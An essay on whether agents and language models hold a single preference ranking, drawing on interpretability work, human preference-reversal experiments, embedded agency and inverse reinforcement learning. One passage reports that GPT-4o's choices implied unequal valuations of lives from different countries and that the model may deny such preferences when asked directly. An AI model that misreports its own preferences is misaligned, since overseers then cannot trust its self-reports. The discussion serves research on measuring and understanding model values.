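The network builds its plans with small filters that copy activation from one square to the next. If a box can go right from one square, a filter makes "right" more active at the next square too. Walls produce negative activation, which the same filters carry back along the route until the last few steps disappear and another route can take over. So the network backtracks without a separate procedure.

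When two routes lead from the same square, the channels for their directions inhibit each other. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes began with similar activation, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The routes compete much like the food and water cells in the invented interleaved mouse. Moves for later are held in separate channels that don't take part in this competition, so one box can move right from a square now and another can move down from it twenty moves later.

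It is unclear whether these activations are preferences. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function. Targets send positive activation back along a route, obstacles send negative activation, and when two routes conflict, the one with higher activation usually wins. But activation doesn't fall as routes get longer, even though each move loses the player 0.1 points and a shorter route is therefore worth more.

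The network usually takes the shorter route because its filters extend a plan only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route connects target to box first. The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly filled-in routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network took the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it took the shorter one. So although the network usually takes shorter routes, none of its activations represents a ranking of routes by length, and it would be wrong to infer a stored preference from its behaviour.

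### Does the planning sit apart?

Planning has no clear beginning on the input side. The filters that first process the image already activate the plan channels next to the boxes and targets. A few channels mostly record where the targets are, but planning starts before the network has finished representing the board. A probe can also read plans from all three layers about equally well.

The output side is more orderly. Some channels copy the box's route into a route for the player, and others pick out the player's next step from it. Four more channels spread that step across the board, which a small final network takes as input. Editing those four channels changed the next move 99.7% of the time. They are a bottleneck, but they carry only a command, much like the signals in Brooks's robots.

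The network can do much of its deliberating before it acts, or revise its plan on the way. The game does not advance while the network computes, so the network finishes choosing each move before making it. But its plan for the rest of the puzzle carries over from one move to the next and can change after the player has set off. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier work on these networks found that they often pause for a few moves before acting, and that their plans change faster during the pause.

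This Sokoban network is a good example of sensible choice without a separate decision stage. It is a better example than Seth's agents because it can prepare for moves it won't make until much later. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structure in four more networks. However, the first network's design favoured local processing from the start, since each filter covers only a three-by-three block of squares. Sokoban is also a poor test of preferences, because every box is worth the same and the player has no body to look after, so the network never has to weigh anything like hunger against thirst.

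### The measured preferences of language models

Language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can answer questions about almost any trade-off. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

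They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. Write $\mu_x$ for the average utility of outcome $x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ for its variance. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, divide the gap between their averages by the spread of that gap:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the parrot has an average of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

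More capable models fitted this description better. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. They also tended to follow their measured utilities when they could answer freely. For instance, when asked which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, they named the one with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

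Some of the utilities were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

The representation theorems show that consistent choices don't require a stored utility. But Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the utilities can be decoded from the activations, at least approximately. This doesn't show that the utilities cause the choices. The models might instead compute each comparison afresh from what they have learned about the options.

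### When the wording changes the answer

If a model's answer depends on how the question is asked, the measured preference may reflect the question rather than the model. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made this kind of criticism in a 2025 paper on measuring the cultural values of language models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as a warning that question format substantially affects what researchers measure.

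Asking in both orders keeps the order from favoring one outcome in the averaged figures. But those figures can't distinguish a model that always answers "A" from one that is indifferent, because both choose each outcome half the time.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. They then added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending on which option came first.

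Some of the most capable of the 29 other models they tested did not show this weakness, choosing an option that could arrive in time in 95–100% of cases. That fits the finding in *Utility Engineering* that consistency increases with capability. But even a very consistent model can have different preferences in different contexts. Gilg and colleagues found that a model told to play a cruel character ranked tasks in nearly the opposite order for some topics. Telling the model "you adore cheese" also shifted its choices.

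A preference can be real even if it depends on context. Mice, for example, value water more when they are thirsty, and thirst gives them a reason to. But a model has no reason to value an option more because of where it appears on the page, so an effect of position is better evidence that the question failed to measure a value.

### Where the values are

Gilg and colleagues looked for an internal value in a language model that changes with context in the same way as the model's choices. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 6,000, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of the request. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic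 excluded from training.

A probe might achieve this just by recognising the kind of task, so the researchers compared its scores for harmful and harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower when the model was in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, but 1.2 points higher when it played the cruel character. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about still scored the harmful tasks lower. The original probe therefore seems to detect how favourably the model treats a task in its current role, rather than just the task's content.

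The researchers also changed the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of two tasks, adding the probe's direction for one description and subtracting it for the other. The change was at most 6% of the activations' usual size. The model chose a task about 99% of the time when the direction was added and about 1% of the time when it was subtracted. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

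This makes a strong case that Gemma has preferences in Spurrett's sense, because an internal state tracks how much the model favours a task, and changing that state changes its choice. Editing the state at the words that described each task also worked, so the choice can depend on a value that the model attaches to an option while it is still reading. This is some evidence against a sharp division between taking in the options and valuing them.

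But it does not show that the model has only one store of values. Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that predicted its preferences, and claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique. Their edits had no comparable effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, although a probe predicted that model's preferences even better. When they retrained Qwen to be sadistic, the probe for its original preferences was almost useless for predicting its new ones. Retraining may therefore have created a partly separate set of values instead of revising the old ones.

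Researchers can often read a value best at one layer of a model and change it best at another. In Gemma, edits worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32. In Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could decode a preference for short- or long-term outcomes best at layer 26, with 99% accuracy, but their edits worked best at layers 19 to 22. A value might be easiest to read after the model has used it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a related mismatch in a model facing conflicting instructions, such as to answer in plain text and to use a structured format. The direction that best separated the cases raised the researchers' score for the intended behaviour only from 0.13 to 0.16, while another that separated them less well raised it to 0.53.

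Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found something that looks more like a decision stage. As Qwen3-4B processed a question, its activations represented how far ahead the relevant outcomes lay, from seconds to centuries. At the markers between the question and the answer, the activations instead split clearly between short-term and long-term preferences. The choice thus seemed to form just before the answer began. However, the experiment made this result likely by presenting a complete question and asking for a single choice. Experiments on people impose a similar serial order when they don't allow participants to move until a signal.

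### A shared workspace

The strongest recent suggestion of a more central arrangement comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. This workspace is supposed to make a small part of the brain's current processing widely available, while the rest goes on automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the available part as activity that we can report, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

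To find a global workspace in a model, the researchers measured how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory for the brain, places these reportable contents in a band of intermediate layers.

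A workspace of this kind could serve some of the functions of a central register. Many later processes could use a value that entered it, which would make the model's stated reasons and its choices more likely to agree. But a shared space for whatever the model is currently considering need not hold a lasting store of preferences, and most processing happens outside it. The method also selects for content the model could put into words, so it might miss a value that changed a choice but that the model could not report.

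The design of these models makes the question harder to answer. Each layer reads from a running list of numbers for each token and adds its own results to it. The list looks central because all the layers share it, but valuation also looks spread out because any layer can add a value to the list. The layers run in a fixed order before each new token, so a model can mix valuation with its other processing and still run its steps one after another.

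Removing the workspace's contents while a model chose between tasks would be more informative than finding more values there. If its choices became random but it could still understand the tasks and write fluently, its values would probably have to pass through the workspace to affect its choices. If the choices still followed the fitted utilities, the values must affect them some other way.

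## What is left of a single preference ranking

A language model that never combines its values in one place might still choose so consistently that one ranking describes everything it does. Whether it then "has a single ranking" depends on what the phrase means. It can mean that one ordering fits all the agent's choices, which the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests. It can mean that the agent compares its options on a common scale at the point where they compete. Or it can mean that the agent stores a central ordering and consults it before acting.

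An agent can satisfy GARP, value options in a common currency, or store an ordering of them without doing the other two. The imaginary worm that tastes nothing and swings its head evenly between two streams satisfies GARP, but it neither values the foods nor stores an ordering of them. The interleaved mouse has only the common currency. It compares food and water on one scale, but it works out each value afresh, and its choice can depend on when the cost signals arrive.

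A mouse could have a central register without a common currency or choices that fit a single ordering. Suppose it keeps a fixed list in memory: flee, drink, eat, rest. Before each action it runs down the list and does the first thing that circumstances allow. It can't trade one item against another, so it has no common currency. If it also skips items at random, its choices won't fit the list or any other ordering.

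Interleaved processing directly challenges only the central register. If valuation happens at many points between the senses and the muscles, there is no single store that every action has to wait for. A common currency can still exist at any one final common path, where values from several sources can compete. But a body has many such paths, and they may use different exchange rates, so the animal as a whole may have no common currency. Suppose the circuit that steers a mouse's eyes treats a sip of water as worth two seeds, while the circuit that steers its legs treats it as worth half a seed. With one seed on the left and one sip on the right, the mouse looks right but runs left.

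There is some evidence that people use a common currency for many types of choice. Spurrett supports this with work such as a 2012 survey by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, in which activity in the ventral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, varied with money, food, drink, consumer goods, pain and social reputation. As with other recordings, though, activity that tracks a reward may not determine the choice.

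### Patterns in choices

Samuelson proposed that having preferences just means making choices that fit an ordering. Interleaved processing can't rule out preferences of this kind, because nothing about the brain is relevant to them. The course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science give a practical reason for defining preferences by choices. People's everyday ideas of belief and desire may differ, so researchers need a shared definition, which decision theory can supply. But such a preference can't explain a choice, because it only summarizes choices. The definition also implies that the tasteless worm likes a mixture of foods.

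The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a less strict view. He thinks something really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. He calls this approach the intentional stance. In one of his examples, the designer of a rival chess program complained that a program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate, although nothing in the program stated such a rule. Similarly, the Sokoban network usually takes shorter routes without ranking routes by length. On this view, an agent's choices must fit an ordering fairly well, with some lapses allowed, but the agent doesn't need a common currency or a central register.

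Spurrett argues that Dennett's work requires real states that carry value. Dennett describes "Skinnerian" creatures, which learn from the consequences of their actions. Spurrett argues that to learn this way, a creature has to register whether its situation is better or worse than some reference, such as the reward it expected. But a creature could evaluate outcomes without first assigning values to its options, as a policy-gradient agent does.

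### Judgements and local values

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and total because it takes account of everything the person considers relevant. Someone who would enjoy a nap but has promised to help a friend move house may prefer, in this sense, to help. Hausman thinks choices can't define preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. A person who puts salt in their coffee, thinking it's sugar, doesn't prefer salty coffee.

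A total evaluation combines unlike considerations, so Hausman's account requires something like a common currency in the person's judgement. A person could reach each judgement afresh, so the account doesn't require a central register, but we should still expect a fairly consistent ordering if it is right. Interleaved processing would threaten such preferences only if no process in the person ever took all the relevant considerations into account. That seems unlikely when someone chooses a house, but quite likely when someone starts correcting a reach within a fifth of a second.

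Spurrett describes preferences more narrowly, as rankings of the actions available in a particular situation, so a dehydrated mouse has one ranking and a mouse that has just seen an owl has another. Of the three kinds of single ranking, he expects only a common currency where options compete.

One could still try to fit a single ordering to such an animal by including the situation in each option. "Drinking when thirsty" would then rank above "eating when thirsty", and "eating when full of water" above "drinking when full of water". But this method can make any two choices consistent, because no two situations are exactly alike. A sensible restriction is to count only differences that change what an option does for the agent, such as thirst, and to ignore others, such as the order in which an experimenter lists the options.

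### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Some of the best-known evidence against a single ordering comes from asking people about the same options in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

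The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. In two of the three experiments they gave the lowest price they would accept to sell the right to play, and in the other they gave the highest price they would pay for it. If both answers came from one preference ranking, the bet a person chose should also have received the higher price.

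In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people gave the long shot a higher price every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 people never made it. The rates below are shares of choices, calculated from Lichtenstein and Slovic's figures.

| People | Price | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
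| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the experiment with real stakes, people made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. One student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times, yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. In principle, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 points fewer.

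In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove most of the reversals, but the reversals persisted. Real money even seemed to make them more common, though later researchers have questioned the measure behind that result.

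Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that the two questions lead people to process the bets differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the other features of the bet, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices supports this. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when the long shot had the smaller one, but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The amounts they could win affected prices but not choices. A single stored ranking can't easily explain this, because anything that changed a bet's place in the ranking should have affected both answers.

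### Could people be misreading a stored ranking?

If people consult a stored ordering, random mistakes alone don't explain their answers in the first experiment. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Random mistakes can move a percentage towards 50%, but not past it. So if a single ordering were behind both answers, it would have to favour the safe bet at most 12% of the time, and people's choices would have to be no better than coin tosses.

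People gave the safe bet the higher price 17% of the time when they had chosen it, compared with 6% when they had chosen the long shot. They also rated their preference as equally strong whether or not they reversed it, so they don't seem to have been indifferent.

The defender has a stronger case if mistakes tend to go in one direction. The economists Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith pointed out in 1986 that a long shot has a wider range of plausible prices than a safe bet. Someone unsure what the bets are worth might ask $8 for a long shot that could pay $16, but would see that $8 was too much for a safe bet that could pay only $4. Uncertainty would then raise the price of the long shot more often than that of the safe bet.

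Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested how much of the effect comes from variable choices. They gave 184 people a long shot with a 25% chance of £50 and a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12. People chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various guaranteed sums. The researchers inferred each bet's value from the sum at which a person would choose the bet about half the time. Finally, people valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider.

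| | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People with the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

The few reversals in the inferred values could mostly be noise around a stable ordering, although noise alone probably wouldn't split them 12 to 1. Noise can't explain the direct valuations, because 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

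The direct valuations were also consistent. People who put a high value on one long shot tended to put a high value on a similar one, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the direct and inferred values of the same long shot was only 0.17. People seem to choose and price in regular ways that have little connection to each other.

One comparison process could in principle produce both choices and prices. In 2005, Joseph Johnson and Jerome Busemeyer used decision field theory to suggest that people price a bet by comparing it with a sum of money, then adjusting the sum until they can't tell which they prefer. If they start halfway between the bet's two payoffs, they start at £25 for the long shot and £6 for the safe bet, and may stop adjusting too soon in both cases. This explains the high price of the long shot, but it predicts too low a price for the safe bet, which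 people slightly overvalued. It also suggests that people who value a bet more highly in their choices should state higher prices for it, but that relationship was weak.

Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either people's choices or their prices the true preference. A stored ordering might still guide the choices while another process produces the prices. The results do rule out a single ordering that produces both with only random error. But they are poor evidence for interleaved processing, because a strictly serial agent could produce the same results by hearing the question, working out values suited to it, and then answering.

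### Built when asked, or never built at all

Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, in a way that depends on the question. If he is right, people have no complete central store of preferences to consult. They may still put their options on a common scale while they answer, and their answers to one kind of question may be consistent, as the slider valuations were. Their answers fail to fit a single ranking only when one combines answers to different kinds of question.

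Preferences that are constructed when needed must be built from something, so some values may still be stored. The student who priced the two bets, for example, already liked money. Constructed preferences can also be consistent. The interleaved mouse constructs the value of water every time, but it can use the same rule each time if its signals arrive together.

In *Does the Brain Calculate Value?*, Ivo Vlaev and colleagues (2011) discuss the more radical possibility that people choose by comparing options without giving any of them an overall value. A hypothetical mouse using such a rule might compare drinking sites two at a time and go to whichever is better in more respects. Vlaev and colleagues review evidence that has led researchers to pay more attention to comparison, and the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have since argued against economic values in the brain.

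| | Closeness | Amount of water | Cover from owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Pond | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Puddle | Worst | Best | Middle |

The stream beats the pond on closeness and water, the pond beats the puddle on closeness and cover, and the puddle beats the stream on water and cover. The mouse's choices form a cycle, so no ordering fits them. The mouse has neither a common currency nor a central register. If it always took the site with more water, its choices would fit an ordering, but it would still never give a site an overall value.

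The comparison-only view is hard to accept as an account of every choice. In the juice experiments, electrical stimulation shifted monkeys' choices in the direction predicted from the values their cells seemed to encode. The view may still be right for some choices, such as those between options whose many features people can easily compare one by one.

### The addict's eyes and feet

Spurrett uses the example of an abstinent addict to illustrate how local copies of preferences can conflict. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking walks past a bar every evening. His eyes turn to the sign, but he keeps walking. On Spurrett's account, alcohol still has a high value in the copy that guides his eyes, but now has a low value in the copy that guides his steps.

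The copies could differ because they change at different speeds. Suppose the man's resolution immediately lowers the value that guides his steps. The copy that guides his eyes changes only with experience, losing a tenth of its value each time he sees the sign and doesn't drink. If his eyes turn whenever this copy is above half its original value, they will turn on the first seven evenings and then stop, though a single drink could start them turning again.

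So far his behaviour fits a single preference ranking. Looking at a sign and having a drink are different actions, so he can consistently rank looking above not looking, and not drinking above drinking. He may have a good reason to look, such as wanting to know how close he is to the bar.

The glances may also not involve value at all. The sign may attract his eyes because it has become important to him, as a snake would be, or because it is bright. An experimenter could compare signs for his favourite drink with equally familiar and conspicuous signs for a drink he never much liked. If he glanced more at the signs for his favourite, that would be some evidence that the glances reflect what the drink used to be worth to him, although importance could still explain them.

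The conflict becomes an inconsistency when both valuations affect the same choice. Suppose the man plans at home to take a quiet street instead of the shorter one with the bar. When he reaches the corner and sees the sign, he walks towards the bar. If nothing about the streets has changed, no fixed ranking of the two routes fits both his plan and the route he takes.

On Samuelson's definition, only what the man does counts, so his walk reveals a preference for the bar's street. His plan counts only if it led him to do something, such as pay for a taxi. On Hausman's account, what matters is what the man judges best at the corner, all things considered, and a pull on his eyes is not a preference. Spurrett can count both valuations as preferences, because each carries a value and helps determine what the man does.

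### When there is no preference to state

The man has inconsistent preferences, rather than none, if we can say which valuation controls his behaviour and when. At home he prefers the quiet street, and within sight of the bar he prefers the other. This description predicts what he will do on a new evening, and it might also predict that he would pay for a taxi if he could book it before leaving home. Both preferences belong to one agent because they control the same body and he bears the consequences of both. If he pays for a taxi and then gets out at the bar, he loses both the fare and the price of the drink.

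Such a description stops being useful if it needs a new exception for every evening, because it then only lists what he did. It also fails if his behaviour at the corner has no pattern. Suppose he takes each street half the time, whatever his mood, the weather or the hour. He might be indifferent between them. If so, a small advantage should decide which one he takes, and he should nearly always choose whichever street has a pound coin on it.

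If the pound makes no difference, he may be torn between two strong valuations and take the street favoured by whichever gets control first, or he may be comparing the streets very erratically. To tell these apart, an experimenter could gradually increase the reward for taking the quiet street. If he took it steadily more often, he would have a noisy preference that one could describe with an average value and a spread, as Mazeika and colleagues did for language models. If rewards over a wide range had no effect, he would neither prefer one street nor rank them equally over that range, even though each of the competing valuations might be definite.

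By contrast, most of the people who reversed their preferences between bets reliably chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, so we can state a preference for each way of asking. But a friend who wanted to give one of them the better bet could not find out which it was just by asking more questions of both kinds. The friend would first have to decide whether choices or prices were the better guide.

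## How to model an artificial agent whose preferences have no single place

Engineers face a version of the friend's problem whenever they try to work out what an artificial agent is aiming at. They usually start from a model that gives the agent exactly one set of preferences. At each step the agent receives an observation, emits an action through a fixed interface, and gets a reward. The value of following a policy, $\pi$, from state $s$ is

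$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value in every state.

Most of the standard model of an agent, with its reward function, policy and observations, does not describe how the agent works, even though it looks like the serial model with a central register. The reward function may only record what the designer wants. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, and points out that the agent need not contain any representation of it. Anything that responds to inputs has a policy, so having one does not imply a particular mechanism. The model does include two assumptions about mechanism. The first is that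 the agent scores its options and takes the highest, which is false of a trained actor after an engineer has deleted its critic. The second is that the environment can affect the agent only through its observations.

### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the second claim with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so events can alter her directly, and her own parts can work against her.

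The standard model describes Alexei. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. This assumption is false for a real robot, because a falling brick could change its policy.

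Being part of the world also makes it harder for an agent to compare options. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five. To work out how likely she is to get a certain amount if she takes the ten, she might divide the probability that she takes it and gets that amount by the probability that she takes it. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse problem for a program that searches for proofs about its own behaviour. The program can prove that if it takes the ten, it will earn nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid only because the program doesn't take the ten, which makes the premise "it takes the ten" false, and anything follows from a false premise.

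This problem affects any agent that ranks its actions by their consequences, whether it does so in one place or many. Whether an agent is embedded is therefore a separate question from where its preferences are located. For example, a robot that kept all its preferences on one removable chip would be both embedded and centralised.

### Where the agent stops

One has to say what an agent includes before asking whether a preference is in it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this always involves a choice. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could count as having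 that as its goal, unless one has a principle for excluding such goals. A robot that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that links its inputs to its outputs.

Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that one has to choose. Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that this could be a reason for choosing one.

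Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers often treat an input-processing step as part of the agent in one formulation and part of the environment in another, and that the best achievable value depends on this choice. Suppose a robot earns 1 for turning left at a red lamp and right at a green one, and the two are equally common, but its camera filter makes both look grey. If the filter is part of the agent, the best policy in this environment is worth 1, although this agent can't follow it. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent receives the same input from both lamps, so the best policy is worth 0.5.

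Where we draw the agent's boundary also affects whether we describe its preferences as interleaved with perception. Suppose an animal has a sensor that responds more strongly to water when the animal is thirsty. If we count the sensor as part of the agent, the agent starts valuing its options while perceiving them. We could instead count the sensor as part of the environment, and then the agent perceives, evaluates and acts in strict sequence, in a world where water gets brighter when the agent is thirsty.

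### An agent that reads its own writing

A language model that reasons in writing makes the choice of boundary harder to avoid. Suppose such an agent has to get its user to a meeting by ten. It finds a train at 7:10 for £25 and another at 8:05 for £40. It writes, "Both arrive in time, and price matters most here," then sends a command to book the early train. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the sentence is both an output and an input.

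One could draw the agent's boundary around the network alone. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) does something like this, treating text as a "language environment" in which choosing a token is an action. The agent then acts a dozen times to write its sentence about price, reading the growing text before each token. That sentence is part of its environment, so someone who changes "price" to "comfort" before the agent books has changed the environment.

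One could also draw the agent's boundary to include its written reasoning. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used way of prompting models to alternate between reasoning and acting, counts a written thought as an action with no effect on the external environment. *Agent models* (2025) goes further and describes the reasoning as internal deliberation. On this view, the booking is the agent's first action on the railway's computers since it looked up the trains, and the remark about price is one of its thoughts, so editing that remark alters the agent's thinking.

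With the wide boundary, the agent reads, deliberates and acts, much as in Hurley's classical sandwich. With the narrow one, it repeats a quick cycle with no long stage of deliberation. The effect of the edit is the same under either boundary. If changing "price" to "comfort" in the written sentence makes the agent book the later train, the sentence helps determine the choice. If the agent still books the early train, the sentence probably just described a choice that the network made some other way.

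In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, Bergstra (2012) requires a decision to produce a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract, which then leads others to act. He admits that this definition is exotic. He says that software agents usually just determine their next action, although a designer could have them record decisions. An agent that writes "book the 7:10" before booking it comes closer to deciding in this sense, but Bergstra also requires explicit intentions and a role that gives the decision authority.

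### When is it worth stopping to think?

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give an agent two kinds of action. Environment actions change the world and can earn reward. Thought actions earn no reward and change only the agent's "thought state", which affects what it does next. Each thought action takes a step, so it delays any later reward.

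Thinking before acting can still help. Suppose the agent's best immediate action is worth 0.6, but after one thought it would follow a better course worth 0.8. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, thinking first is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so an agent that is improving its policy should learn to think. But the best possible policy in this model never thinks, because it takes the better course at once and gets 0.8.

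Hanna and Corrado show both stages in a corridor of ten squares with a reward at one end. The agent has two thought states, each with its own habit, and it starts in the one whose habit leads away from the reward. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states and then walk to the reward. After four rounds, it walks straight there from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is far away, and after ten rounds it doesn't think at all.

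An agent may therefore learn to use a separate deliberation step while its policy is poor, and drop that step once the policy works as well without it. The corridor is a very easy case, though, and nothing changes while the agent thinks, unlike on a motorway. A language model also keeps meeting new problems, so thinking may never stop being useful to it.

### One policy, three explanations

Drawing a boundary still doesn't show what the agent wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how little one can infer from behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner that turns reward functions into policies, and they attribute any irrationality to the planner.

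A robot might charge when its battery is low and collect litter when the battery is full. One can define a reward, $R$, that gives 1 for whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 for the alternative. At least three pairs of a reward and a decision rule then fit its behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | Low battery: charge / collect | Full battery: charge / collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | $R$ | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
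| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | $-R$ | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine | Always zero | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Suppose three robots all charge when their battery is low and collect when it is full. The first does what it most prefers, the second does what it least prefers, and the third has no preferences. Any other reward function also fits this behavior if it is paired with a planner that turns it into the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help identify its preferences.

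Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a sensible account of the robot into its opposite requires only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. The account in which the robot is indifferent is even simpler, since it needs little more than the policy.

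A sensible account of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. If they are right, an observer who prefers simple explanations would tend to choose one of the others.

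Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the agent's reward or planner that can't be inferred from observations. A natural one is that the agent is fairly competent, so what it reliably brings about is roughly what it wants.

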